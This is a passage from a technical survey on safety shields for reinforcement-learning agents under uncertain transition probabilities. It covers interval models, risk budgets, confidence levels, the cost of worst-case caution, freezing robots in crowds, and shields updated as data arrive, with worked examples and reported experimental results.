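Some environments contain a real opponent as well as chance events with uncertain probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) adds probability intervals to games in which several players move at the same time. If two players have opposite aims, the player who picks the probabilities sides with the agent's opponent. In the paper's tests, performance in solving these games was comparable to that for games with exact probabilities.

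### With no data and with unlimited data

Without data, the interval for every outcome on the graph runs from 0 to 1. The opponent then puts all the probability on the most dangerous outcome, and the recursion becomes

xₕ(s) = min max xₕ₋₁(s′), taking the maximum over s′ in T_U(s, a).

The calculation starts with a risk of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, so it can only produce 0 or 1. A state has a risk of 1 exactly when the search that solves the worst-case game marks it within h passes. If the horizon is long enough, the states whose risk stays at 0 form the winning region. The shield is then the same as the worst-case shield for any limit the designer sets below 100%.

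As the number of observations of each action grows without limit, the intervals shrink to the true probabilities. The opponent then has nothing left to choose, and the recursion becomes that of an ordinary MDP.

The ledge example lies between these two cases. The table uses the one-sided 95% limit and assumes that the robot never slips during the test and that the slip probability is the same everywhere on the ledge.

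| Slip-free steps | Upper limit on the slip probability | Upper limit on the risk of a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 25.9% |
| 585 | 0.51% | 4.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.99% |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine the intervals with a risk budget. The budgets for the next states must now fit within the current budget q for every choice the opponent could make:

max Σ p(s′) q(s′) ≤ q.

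After 585 slip-free steps, a risk budget of 5% per mission allows ten steps on the ledge, or one crossing. After 3,000 slip-free steps, it allows 51 steps, enough for five crossings, which is the same number the shield allowed when it used the exact probability.

A lower bound of exactly zero can prevent the agent from reaching a goal in the worst case. If the probability that a push opens a jammed door lies between 0 and 0.3, the opponent can keep the door shut forever. With a lower bound of one in 100 million, a robot that keeps pushing will eventually get through with probability 1. Brorholt and colleagues therefore require a positive lower bound for every possible transition, as do Suilen and colleagues. Galesloot and colleagues, whose safety requirement includes reaching a target, set the smallest lower bound at 10⁻⁸.

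With such a floor, an interval MDP without data differs slightly from the worst-case game, because the door always opens eventually. The floor is justified only if the designer is sure that the door can open. It has a negligible effect when the goal is to avoid unsafe states over a short horizon.

### Confidence in the model and risk under the model

The risk limit is guaranteed only if the intervals contain the true probabilities. Otherwise, the risk may be anything up to 100%. The confidence level is the probability that the data produce intervals that contain the true probabilities.

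With a 5% risk limit and 95% confidence, the overall chance of a fall on one crossing could therefore be as high as

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%.

This sum doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure, which have different effects. The falls that the risk limit permits occur on scattered crossings, but a wrong interval affects every crossing made under that shield. If a company installs the same shield on 1,000 robots that work on identical ledges, there may be a 5% chance that all 1,000 exceed the limit.

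The interval in the last row of the ledge table is wrong, because the true risk of a crossing, 0.996%, is slightly above the calculated limit of 0.994%. A ledge with a slip probability of 0.001 has a 5.0% chance of producing 3,000 slip-free steps, so this is one of the misleading records that 95% confidence permits. A more typical record of 3,000 steps would contain about three slips and give a limit of 2.6%.

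Higher confidence requires little extra data, so a designer who plans to use the same shield on many machines should choose a confidence level far above 95%.

### Shields built from simulator samples

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend their optimality result for risk budgets to intervals, but now compare only with policies that are safe for every set of probabilities within the intervals. The shield may block a policy that is safe in the true environment but unsafe in another that fits the data. They also prove that the resulting loss of reward disappears as the intervals narrow.

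The proof does not show how many samples are enough. One of its bounds depends on how long a run may take to either fail or become permanently safe. The general formula puts that length at 10³¹ steps for a model with ten states and a smallest probability of 0.001. Experiments are a better guide to how fast the loss shrinks.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used six simulated environments: two versions of Pac-Man, two grids with bombs, and two tasks in which an agent keeps a media player's buffer from running empty. They compared four ways to give the shield its probabilities:

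- the exact values
- the observed frequencies
- intervals with a known graph
- intervals with an unknown graph and a known minimum probability

For the last three, they took between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. The intervals had an overall confidence of 95%.

With the fewest samples, it was sometimes impossible to build an interval shield for a slippery version of Pac-Man, where one move in ten goes in an unintended direction. The intervals were so wide that no policy could meet even a 50% risk limit in the worst case. Without the graph, the designer also needed a minimum number of samples to rule out unseen transitions.

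Once an interval shield existed, the agents met the safety requirement. With few samples, they stayed well within the risk limit but earned less reward. As the number of samples grew, their rewards came close to those of agents whose shield used the exact probabilities.

Shields built on observed frequencies often broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. They still often earned high rewards, for instance in Pac-Man, so an operator who looked only at rewards might have preferred the unsafe shield.

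The experiments are stronger evidence against using the observed frequencies than for the safety of using intervals. The researchers evaluated each agent on 15 episodes and repeated the training with three random seeds. Fifteen episodes without an accident rule out only risks above 18%, so they are far too few to check the 5% limit in ordinary Pac-Man or the 1% limit in one of the grids. The other four environments had a limit of 50%. The evidence that the interval shield is safe therefore comes mainly from the proof.

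The experiments also used a simpler shield, which adds the same amount of spare risk budget to each possible next state, whereas in the proof the agent can divide that budget freely among them. This rule makes learning easier but is more cautious, so some of the lost reward may come from it rather than from the intervals.

This way of sampling is practical only in a simulator. Sampling each of the five actions 20,000 times in each cell of the 225-cell grid takes 22.5 million steps, many of them next to a bomb.

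### Shields built from old records

Galesloot and colleagues added shields to two existing algorithms for improving an old policy from a fixed set of records. One is baseline bootstrapping, and the other penalizes actions whose value is uncertain. The designer also has to supply the transition graph and the lists of unsafe and target states.

There were four test environments:

- randomly generated MDPs with 50 states, including five traps
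- a boat that earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall
- a slippery frozen lake with holes, on a grid of 8 by 8 cells
- a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states

The risk limit was 1% in Pac-Man and 20% in the others. The confidence in the whole set of intervals was 90%. This shield does not account for past risks, so it does not cap the total risk of a run.

Galesloot and colleagues repeated every experiment 1,000 times, collecting new records each time. They reported the average score over all runs and the average over the worst ten, or 1%. The second figure matters to a designer who has only one set of records, which may be an unlucky one.

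The shields helped most when data were scarce, and they generally improved the worst runs more than the average. In Pac-Man, the worst ten runs with a shield scored better on average than all the runs without one, at every dataset size. On the frozen lake, small datasets led to policies that stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal. With large datasets, algorithms with and without shields usually reached similar scores.

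Some of this advantage probably comes from the graph rather than the estimated probabilities, because the algorithms without shields used neither the graph nor the list of unsafe states. Galesloot and colleagues also used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives very wide intervals. On the frozen lake, if each move has three possible outcomes, the interval for an action with 100 records extends about 0.22 in each direction. With four records, it covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so the calculation is close to the worst-case game. A comparison with a purely worst-case shield would have shown how much the records added.

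In Pac-Man, narrowing the intervals to 0.01 in each direction would take at least 80,000 records of every action in every state. The shield probably found no action within the 1% limit in many states. In those states, it allowed every action within one percentage point of the lowest calculated risk. This fallback can still be useful because it ranks actions by worst-case risk, but the 1% guarantee does not apply when it is used.

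The stated confidence is also only approximate for small datasets, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to intervals centred on the observed frequency and Galesloot and colleagues centre theirs on an estimate that includes imaginary observations of every outcome. On the frozen lake, they add four per outcome. After 100 slip-free steps on the ledge, the same rule would centre the interval at 3.7% instead of zero. The shift matters less as records accumulate.

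The safety results are also indirect. Only unsafe states have negative rewards in these environments, so a policy with a negative score must sometimes enter one. A policy with a positive score may too, because rewards for success can outweigh occasional accidents. With shields, the average score stayed above zero in three of the four environments and started slightly below zero in the random MDPs.

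The old policy that produced the records was half random in three of the environments and 95% random in the waterfall environment. Records from a real factory or vehicle would probably cover fewer actions and leave more of the intervals wide.

In some environments, the old policy with a shield performed worse when the dataset was larger. The extra data narrowed the intervals, which lowered the calculated risks and let more actions pass the fixed limit. The old policy chose partly at random, so it took some of these actions. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen limits that worked well for small datasets, where the wide intervals exaggerated the risks. A designer who sets a loose limit to offset this exaggeration has to tighten it as the intervals narrow.

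## What worst-case caution costs and how to reduce it

When data are scarce, interval shields keep agents safe but lower their rewards, and a shield built only on the transition graph can lower them further. Designers can't measure this loss exactly in a real environment, because they don't know the transition probabilities needed to tell which blocked actions were acceptable. Researchers therefore measure it in simulators, where they set the probabilities themselves.

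### Measuring conservativeness

One way to measure the effect of worst-case caution is to compare the agent's reward with that of an agent whose shield uses the true probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues call such a shield an oracle. In one of their environments, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, which is more likely to drag it in the closer it gets. With the oracle, the trained agent scored 19.86 and crashed in 4.5% of episodes. With a shield that assumed the worst case within probability intervals learned from data, it scored 8.27 and crashed in about 4%. The second agent lost more than half of the reward and was hardly any safer. Some of the gap may have arisen because this shield changed during training and each change disrupted learning. An agent with no shield scored 30.35 but crashed in 99.2% of episodes, so its score is a poor baseline.

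Another measure is the share of an agent's choices that the shield allows. Heck and colleagues tested an agent that ignored safety in a slippery corridor with a pit. Without a shield, it fell into the pit with probability 12.5%. The table compares a worst-case shield with one they built from the agent's records to keep total risk within the limit.

| Risk limit | Choices allowed by the worst-case shield | Choices allowed by the shield built from records |
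|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 20.2% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 96.8% |

Under the 20% limit, the agent was already safe enough, yet the worst-case shield blocked 98% of its choices. Under the 5% limit, the other shield was just as strict, so the worst-case model added no extra restriction by this measure. The extra restriction therefore depends on how much risk the designer is willing to accept.

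The share of choices that a worst-case shield allows also depends on the agent. In a drone delivery task, the shield allowed 16% of the choices made by an agent that ignored safety, but 98.7% of those made by an agent trained to prefer safe choices. A designer should measure this share with the agent they plan to use.

Researchers also count how often a shield finds no action within its risk limit. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random, Brorholt and colleagues' shield mostly fell back on the actions closest in risk to the safest one. Despite this caution, the trained agent was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's 5% limit. Familiar routes had narrower intervals, so they looked safer than unexplored routes that may have been better.

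### A drone in the wind

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how the risk limit changes a drone's route. The drone has to deliver a package without hitting a building. It moves on a grid where each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone that way. The researchers trained one agent without a shield and others with shields that limited the risk over 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%.

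At a limit of zero the probabilities make no difference, so this shield was a worst-case shield that looked 20 steps ahead. Its agent took the longest path, around a building, and ended with a lower reward. Under the 3% and 5% limits, agents flew between the buildings. They stayed only slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent, which took the shortest and narrowest path. They also learned faster and earned higher rewards than the unshielded agent or the zero-limit agent.

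A little extra distance from a wall greatly reduces the risk of a crash because gusts are rare. Beside a wall, there is a 5% chance of a gust that can cause a crash. One cell further out, the wind may have to displace the drone twice in a row, which has a probability of 0.25%. A worst-case model can treat both cells as equally dangerous. Raising the limit from zero to 3% allowed the drone to fly through the gap between the buildings, and raising it again to 5% changed the route little.

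### Why the cost grows with time

Over a few steps, the worst case may be only slightly worse than what chance could plausibly produce, but over many steps the gap becomes large. Suppose that while the water tank's valve is open, the inflow each second is 1 or 2 litres and the outflow is 0 or 1. Each value is equally likely, and all the flows are independent. The level then rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres a second, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

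Over three seconds, the worst possible rise is 6 litres, which has a probability of 1/64, or 1.6%. A designer who accepts a 2% risk could therefore let the agent open the valve at 94 litres, one litre above the worst-case limit of 93.

Over 50 seconds, the worst possible rise is 100 litres. The rise has the same distribution as the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, so it averages 50 litres and is at most 62 litres with probability 99.4%. The chance of the full 100 litres is about 1 in 10³⁰. If the valve had to stay open for 50 seconds after each switch, a worst-case shield could never let the agent open it, even with the tank almost empty, while a shield with a 1% risk limit could let the agent open it at any level up to 37 litres.

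Over n seconds, the worst-case rise exceeds the average rise by n litres, while the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation, is only √(n/2) litres. This is because the opponent makes every second unlucky, whereas random lucky and unlucky seconds largely cancel out.

This saving depends on the flows being independent from one second to the next. Suppose each flow is still equally likely to take either value but then keeps it for all 50 seconds, as might happen if a drain stays blocked. The records for any single second would look the same as before, but the tank would now gain 100 litres with probability 1/4. The worst-case model covers this case because it does not assume independence. Before relying on the figure of 62 litres, the designer has to check how the flows in successive seconds are related, not only how often each value occurs.

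In the gravity task, Brorholt and colleagues found that the agent earned less reward as they lengthened the horizon of their interval shield. With a horizon of 25 steps, it scored 22.16 and crashed in 21.5% of episodes. At 100 steps it scored 8.27 and crashed in 4.0%, and at 200 steps it scored 1.24 and crashed in 1.5%. Most of the safety gain came from the increase to 100 steps, and going on to 200 removed most of the remaining reward while reducing the crash rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

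### Robots that freeze in crowds

In a dense crowd, worst-case caution can stop a robot altogether. A person who can walk at 1.5 metres per second may be anywhere within 4.5 metres after three seconds. In a hall with one person for every ten square metres, about six people could reach any given spot in that time, so a robot that enters only spots nobody else could reach will not move.

A robot moving among people may stop or make unnecessary manoeuvres because its planner classifies every forward path as unsafe. Trautman and Krause described this as the freezing robot problem in 2010. *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots, attributes it to planners that do not model how people make room for a robot.

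A planner can freeze even without assuming the worst. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a basic planner with their own system, which learns to pick a group walking in a suitable direction and follow it. The basic planner predicts that everyone will keep walking at their current velocity, and steers towards the goal while keeping its distance from people. In 500 test runs through recorded crowds, where people did not react to the robot, the basic planner stood still in 5.6% of time steps and ran out of time in 15% of runs. The crowd-following robot stood still in 0.1% of time steps and never ran out of time, but it collided with someone in 12% of runs, compared with 9% for the basic planner.

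When simulated people moved aside for the robot, neither planner collided, and the basic one ran out of time in only 2% of runs. Much of the work since 2010 has tried to model such reactions, but a robot that relies on them is at risk when people don't react. Zhu and colleagues also tested CrowdAttn, a learned planner that models how people and robots interact. It never collided when the people in the recorded scenes reacted to it, but collided in 44% of runs when they did not.

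The crowd-following robot also crossed a busy science museum 20 times without colliding or freezing. A supervisor held its handle throughout, and 20 runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above 14%. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) reports that many demonstrations in dense crowds include no tests at densities beyond those used in development. Success in those demonstrations may therefore not carry over to denser crowds.

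The assumption that people will make room lets the robot move. Most remedies for over-cautious shields similarly rule out some of the opponent's options, and the guarantee fails if the environment takes one of those options.

### Sharing parameters

Suppose the designer divides the ledge into ten cells, one for each step, and estimates a separate slip probability for each. To be 95% sure that all ten upper limits are right, the designer can allow each a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Each cell then needs 1,033 slip-free steps, or 10,330 in total, before the shield can open the ledge under a 5% risk limit. If one slip probability applies to the whole ledge, a total of 585 slip-free steps is enough.

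Engelen and colleagues automate this kind of pooling. The designer labels each transition with a formula, such as p for a slip and 1 − p for an advance, but doesn't need to know the value of p. Their program then pools the records of all actions whose outcomes carry the same set of labels.

Their program also uses the worst case to reduce how much data the designer needs. It uses only the transition graph and the rewards to calculate the best and worst total reward that could follow each action. If one action's best result is worse than another's worst result, the designer needs no data about the first action. The parcel robot's road always takes 40 steps, so the designer can ignore a detour that takes at least 50, however slippery it is.

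Much of the saving in steps on the ledge remains even if the cells differ. If R is the risk of a whole crossing, the chance of n slip-free crossings is (1 − R)ⁿ, however the risk is divided among the cells. Fifty-nine slip-free crossings, or 590 steps, are therefore enough to establish the 5% limit. Setting ten separate limits takes more than 17 times as many steps because the opponent can raise every cell to its limit at once. If every cell were at its limit, the chance of 10,330 slip-free steps would be about 1 in 10²³, so the data practically rule out the ledge that the designer would be guarding against.

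The 59 crossings are weak evidence about the safety of a robot that walks back and forth over one cell, since all of the risk could be in that cell. To estimate that robot's risk, the designer needs either separate data or the assumption that the cells are alike.

### Linking the opponent's choices

Interval MDPs waste data in this way because of their rectangularity. A weaker form, s-rectangularity, allows the probabilities for different actions in the same state to depend on one another but keeps different states independent. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), the weaker form keeps many of the theoretical advantages of the stronger one.

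An example from Grand-Clément's lecture notes shows the benefit of linking the uncertainty across actions. One action leads to a good state with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, where p may be anything from 0 to 1. If an opponent can choose p separately for each action, it can make both fail. If the same p applies to both, an agent that chooses between them by tossing a coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. As Suilen and colleagues point out, this kind of model assumes that the opponent cannot see the agent's latest action before choosing. A shield that evaluates each action on its own cannot use the benefit, because the opponent can still make either one fail.

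Accounting for links between the transition probabilities of different states could further reduce the performance lost to caution. Such links arise naturally when several transitions share a parameter, but *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that the usual step-by-step recursion typically fails for them. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that the problem can be NP-hard even when the set of probabilities is convex.

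Some sets that link states are easy to solve but may not reduce caution. In an r-rectangular set, every transition probability comes from mixing a few shared distributions, and the opponent chooses each of these distributions independently. Grand-Clément proves that if rewards do not depend on the next state, the worst case for any policy that depends only on the current state is exactly as bad as if the opponent chose separately for every state and action.

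When an unknown probability is shared and stays fixed, an agent can also do better by remembering past outcomes. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the best policy without memory loses an average of 1/3 per step in the worst case. An agent that remembers where its first move led, and then acts as if that outcome is the more likely one, loses only about 1/4 per step in the long run. This memory would not help against an opponent that could choose a new probability at every step.

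### Limiting how often the opponent strikes

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) proposes a different restriction. The environment normally follows known probabilities, and the opponent may depart from them only a limited number of times. To compute the risk, the designer adds the number of remaining strikes, k, to the state. Adapted to the least risk within h steps, the recursion for k above zero is

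xₕ(s, k) = min max { Σ T(s, a, s′) xₕ₋₁(s′, k), max Σ p(s′) xₕ₋₁(s′, k − 1) }.

The minimum is over actions. The first sum uses the normal probabilities T, and the second uses the worst probabilities p that the opponent can choose by using up one strike. When k is zero, only the first sum remains and the model is an ordinary MDP.

Suppose the tank normally gains 1 litre a second, and the opponent can strike in at most 12 of 50 seconds, raising the gain to 2 litres in each. The tank then gains at most 62 litres, the same as the 99.4% limit for random flows. The 2012 paper justifies this approach by saying that a designer can set the limit on strikes high enough that exceeding it is very unlikely. Calculating that probability again requires an assumption about how strikes depend on one another.

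The method suits hazards that do harm only when they accumulate. If a car's distance sensor can miss at most three readings in a row, the shield only has to leave enough room for three steps without a reading. The method does not help on the ledge, because one strike is enough to make the robot fall.

Grand-Clément points out another limitation, which is that the agent has to know how many strikes the opponent has used. An agent that sees a slip usually cannot tell whether the opponent caused it or it happened by chance. If the agent cannot count the strikes, it can stay safe by planning as if all of them remained, but it then loses part of the benefit. The model also becomes k + 1 times as large.

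The designer can instead cap the factor by which the opponent can raise the probability of any outcome. If the normal slip probability is 0.001 and the opponent can multiply it by at most five, a crossing carries a risk of 4.9%, just within the limit. For a single random outcome, assuming this opponent is equivalent to averaging over the worst fifth of cases, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. A factor of one gives the ordinary average, and larger factors move the result towards the worst case. The designer still has to supply the normal probability and justify the factor.

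### Tighter intervals and priors

Narrower intervals also reduce caution, but some methods narrow them faster than the data justify. In the gravity task, Brorholt and colleagues' agent scored −2.56 and never crashed when its intervals came from Hoeffding's inequality. It scored 8.27 with linearly updating intervals, which move both ends of a starting interval towards the observed frequency.

With Brorholt and colleagues' settings and a starting interval from 0 to 1, the upper limit on the slip probability after n slip-free steps on the ledge is 10/(n + 10). The shield could open the ledge after 1,945 such steps, compared with about 70,500 under Hoeffding's inequality. But intervals computed this way have no statistical guarantee. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the interval for heads is about one percentage point wide and has only a 27% chance of containing the true value of one half.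 The exact limit does have a guarantee and needs 585 slip-free steps.

A Bayesian designer can narrow the set with a prior. For example, a prior equivalent to one slip in 1,000 steps makes the designer 95% sure that the slip probability is below 0.3%. At 0.3%, a crossing carries a risk of 3.0%. But if the prior is based on ledges unlike this one, the designer may allow the agent onto an icy ledge without testing it.

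### Judging two policies by the same worst case

A designer who wants to replace an existing policy can sometimes be less cautious without narrowing the intervals. A standard test accepts a new policy only if its worst case is better than the old policy's best case. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) point out that when the model is very uncertain, the old policy may fail this test even when compared with itself.

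In one example, the new policy earns 1 more than the old one in a state where the designer knows all the probabilities. Both policies then face the same unknown transition, worth either 10 or −10, so the new policy earns 11 or −9 in total and the old one earns 10 or −10. The standard test compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the old policy's best, 10, and rejects the new policy, although it earns 1 more whichever value the transition has.

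Petrik and colleagues instead look for the policy π with the largest guaranteed improvement over the old policy π₀:

max min [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π₀, ξ)].

Here ρ is the expected total reward, and the opponent must use the same transition probabilities ξ for both policies. Solving this exactly is NP-hard. The paper's approximation treats the probabilities for the old policy's actions as known, which is reasonable if that policy produced many records.

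The guarantee is only that the new policy will earn at least as much reward as the old one. If the old policy causes too many accidents, the new one may too.

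## Updating the shield as data arrive

Some of the caution in a worst-case model comes only from missing data, so a designer can reduce it by collecting data while the agent works and periodically recomputing the shield.

### The update loop

The agent acts under the current shield while a program counts every transition. After a set number of episodes (runs from start to finish), the program re-estimates the transition probabilities from all the counts so far and computes a new shield. Brorholt and colleagues do this every 1,000 episodes. They know the transition graph but start with no counts, so the graph alone determines their first shield. The agent keeps improving its policy throughout.

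Each update is another chance to be misled by an unlucky record. If a designer plans ten updates and wants 95% confidence in all ten shields, each shield can have at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The parcel robot would then need 1,033 slip-free steps to open the ledge instead of 585. Brorholt and colleagues, who compute their intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, divide the permitted error among the transitions but not among the updates, so their 90% confidence applies to each shield separately and confidence in the whole series is lower.

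### The exploration trap

With no data, the slip probability on the ledge could be anything up to 1, so an interval shield closes the ledge. The robot takes the road, which provides no data about the ledge. The ledge's count is therefore still zero at the next update, and the shield could stay the same through years of parcel deliveries.

Brorholt and colleagues found that a simple update loop can fail in this way. A robust shield, which assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals, blocks both actions that the data show to be dangerous and actions that nobody has tried, because both have a high worst-case risk.

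The intervals are enough to separate the two cases. Suppose the risk limit is 20%. If the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, more data could show that the action is acceptable. If the range is 25% to 30%, the action is too dangerous under every set of probabilities that fits the data, and there is little reason to try it again. A robust shield uses only the upper end of the range, 30%, so it blocks the action in both cases.

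An optimistic shield uses the lower end of each range, so it would allow the action with a range of 10% to 30% and block the one with a range of 25% to 30%. This avoids the trap, but it exposes the agent to dangers that nobody has measured yet. For example, it would let the robot onto an untested ledge even if the robot would slip there on half its steps.

Brorholt and colleagues' main remedy is to let the agent explore outside the shield. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of taking a random action from the full list, including blocked actions. At the depot, where the robot has two routes, this would send it onto the ledge in 2.5% of missions. If it crossed the whole ledge each time, it would need about 2,360 missions on average to complete the 59 crossings required before the shield allows the ledge.

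### Tests in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations of the loop and repeated each run 100 times. Besides the gravity well and the aircraft task, they used three environments:

- antlion, where an ant has to get around a predator and is more likely to slip towards it the closer it gets
- sinkholes, which has several goals and several holes, and where the agent may slip in a random direction
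- crossroads, where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long

They compared robust and optimistic shields, a shield built on a point estimate, the oracle shield, which uses the true probabilities, and an agent with no shield. The standard version was a robust shield with linearly updating intervals, a 5% risk limit and a horizon of 100 steps.

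In most environments, the agent had about as many accidents during training with this shield as with the oracle. The unshielded agent was generally less safe, especially in the crossroads and gravity tasks, despite a large penalty for accidents.

Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. The table gives the final policy's average reward and share of unsafe episodes for three update intervals.

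| Environment | Every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 episodes | Every 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.72; 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74; 9.7% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 57.05; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% |
| Gravity | −2.32; 0.0% | 8.27; 3.9% | 12.92; 8.2% |

In the aircraft and antlion tasks, the most frequent updates produced the least safe policies. This may be because an early update commits the agent to a route before it has seen the alternatives. In the gravity task, frequent updates kept the agent safe but left it with no reward.

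The time before the first update also matters because the first shield may offer little protection. With no counts, almost every action seemed unsafe, so the shield mostly used its fallback rule, which allows any action within one percentage point of the safest. That rule blocks very few actions when nearly all of them look equally bad.

Robust shields did not always lead to safer policies than optimistic ones. In the aircraft task, where familiar routes looked safer than untried ones, robust shields kept the agent on the imperfect route it had found first. An optimistic shield would have let the agent try other routes until experience showed they were dangerous.

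The point estimate caused a different problem in the antlion task, where the agent that used it almost never left the area around the start. Agents with robust interval shields reached the goal along narrow paths. The estimate's prior probably explains this, because it counts every possible outcome as if the agent had already seen it nine times. On the ledge, this prior would put the slip probability at 50% before the first step and at 7.6% after 100 slip-free steps, more than twice the exact upper limit. The shield would need 1,742 slip-free steps before it allowed the ledge.

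In the crossroads task, the agent took the dangerous road with every tested horizon up to 75 steps, earning 9.57 and having an accident in 40.1% of episodes. With horizons of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road, earned 5.12 and had no accidents.

These figures make sense only if most of the danger lies near the end of the road. If the risk were the same on every step, a 40.1% risk over 100 steps would mean a risk of about 6% over the first 12, and even a 12-step shield with accurate probabilities would have blocked the road. More data would not have corrected the shields with shorter horizons, because they left out the risk on the later part of the road when the agent chose its route.

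### What exploring outside the shield costs

When Brorholt and colleagues limited random exploration to actions the shield allowed, the agent stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. This kept it from finding better routes in the antlion and gravity tasks. In some other environments, the first route was good enough and the restriction did not significantly change the reward.

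However, the guarantee does not cover the random steps. Suppose an agent is beside a pit and one of its four actions leads into it. A 5% chance of a random action gives it a 1.25% chance of stepping into the pit at each step, or about 12% over ten such steps. Even a shield with a perfect model cannot prevent this, because the agent ignores the shield on random steps. The random exploration also continues after the agent has learned all it needs to know about the pit.

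Under a more selective rule, the agent would explore a blocked action only if the lower end of its risk range is still below the limit. The agent would then avoid the pit once it had enough data to conclude that the pit is deadly, but it might have to fall in several times first. Brorholt and colleagues suggest favouring states and actions with few observations, or starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter.

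A planned test is better than random exploration for a hazard the designer can identify in advance. Fifty-nine deliberate crossings give the robot the same risk of falling as 59 accidental ones, but the designer can put a net under the ledge before the deliberate ones.

### Learning the graph as well

Brorholt and colleagues' method requires a complete transition graph. Waga, Castellano and colleagues build a worst-case model without one in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022). Their program arranges every recorded sequence of actions and outcomes in a tree. It then merges points in the tree that appear to lead to the same futures, and solves a safety game on the result.

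Merging positions lets the shield block some dangerous actions the agent has not yet tried. If two positions have behaved alike so far and the agent crashes after turning left in one of them, the shield also blocks the left turn in the other. But if the program merges two positions that actually behave differently, the shield may block a harmless action. Waga and colleagues therefore merge positions only if they share a long enough sequence of moves and outcomes, and they require longer sequences when episodes are short.

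Waga and colleagues' shield treats untried actions as safe, which avoids the exploration trap. They prove that the shield becomes safe in the limit, provided the agent eventually tries every allowed action and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. This guarantee does not protect against the first accident, and the agent usually has to cause one before the shield can block the action responsible.

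They trained agents 30 times in each of seven simulated tasks. In every task, their shield led to fewer episodes with undesired behaviour during training than either no shield or an earlier method that also needs no model. Compared with no shield, such episodes fell by about 77% in a car-racing task, but by only about 20% in a task with two robots on a small grid.

The final policy was worse with the shield than without it in two tasks. On the grid, 73% of test episodes were safe with the shield and 80% without it, probably because the shield had also blocked some useful exploration. The method assumes that the program can observe the environment's moves, such as the water flowing into a tank, and that nothing else is random. Waga and colleagues removed other sources of randomness from their test tasks.

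*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) describes a method for environments with random outcomes, in which the agent starts exploring before the MDP is known. A program uses the agent's records to learn an MDP that covers only safety-relevant features, computes a shield from it, and repeats both steps as more records come in. The agent therefore collects its first records without a learned shield.

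### Starting from a proved model

An engineer often knows the form of a physical law but not its constants. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* uses this knowledge to update a shield without exploring outside it. One example is a train that has to stop before a certain point on the track. If the driver commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is

a = θu + φ,

where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield keeps a lower bound θ₁ on θ and an upper bound φ₁ on φ. If the strongest braking command is B, the train is certain to slow down by at least θ₁B − φ₁, so from speed v it can stop within

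v² / 2(θ₁B − φ₁).

Suppose v is 20 metres per second, B is 1 metre per second squared and φ₁ is 0.1. If the designer knows only that θ is at least 0.6, the train may need 400 metres to stop. If measurements raise the lower bound to 0.9, it needs at most 250 metres, so the shield can let it keep its speed for longer.

The designer proves in advance that the shield is safe for any values within the bounds, and that tighter bounds cannot turn a safe state into an unsafe one. While the train runs, the program only has to tighten the bounds.

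This approach avoids the trap because the same constants govern every action. The train can learn how well its emergency brakes work from gentle acceleration far from the stopping point, without having to brake dangerously late. Similarly, the parcel robot could learn about the ledge from a strip of the same material on the ground, if the designer could justify assuming that the robot is equally likely to slip on both.

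The method also limits the total probability of error over repeated updates. The designer sets this limit, and each statistical update uses up part of it. When none is left, the shield keeps using the last bounds. The agent may choose which measurements to average, but it must choose before seeing their values so that it cannot discard unfavourable ones. It also cannot reuse a measurement in a later update. If the environment fits the model, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the limit the designer set.

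The researchers compared this shield with a version whose bounds never changed, and with no shield. The table gives average rewards after training and the unshielded agent's average number of crashes during training.

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
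| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in any task, consistent with the proof for environments that fit the model. The adaptive shield also recovered most of the reward that the fixed one lost. In the bridge task, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. The robot never learned to cross with the fixed shield, which could not use what the robot saw.

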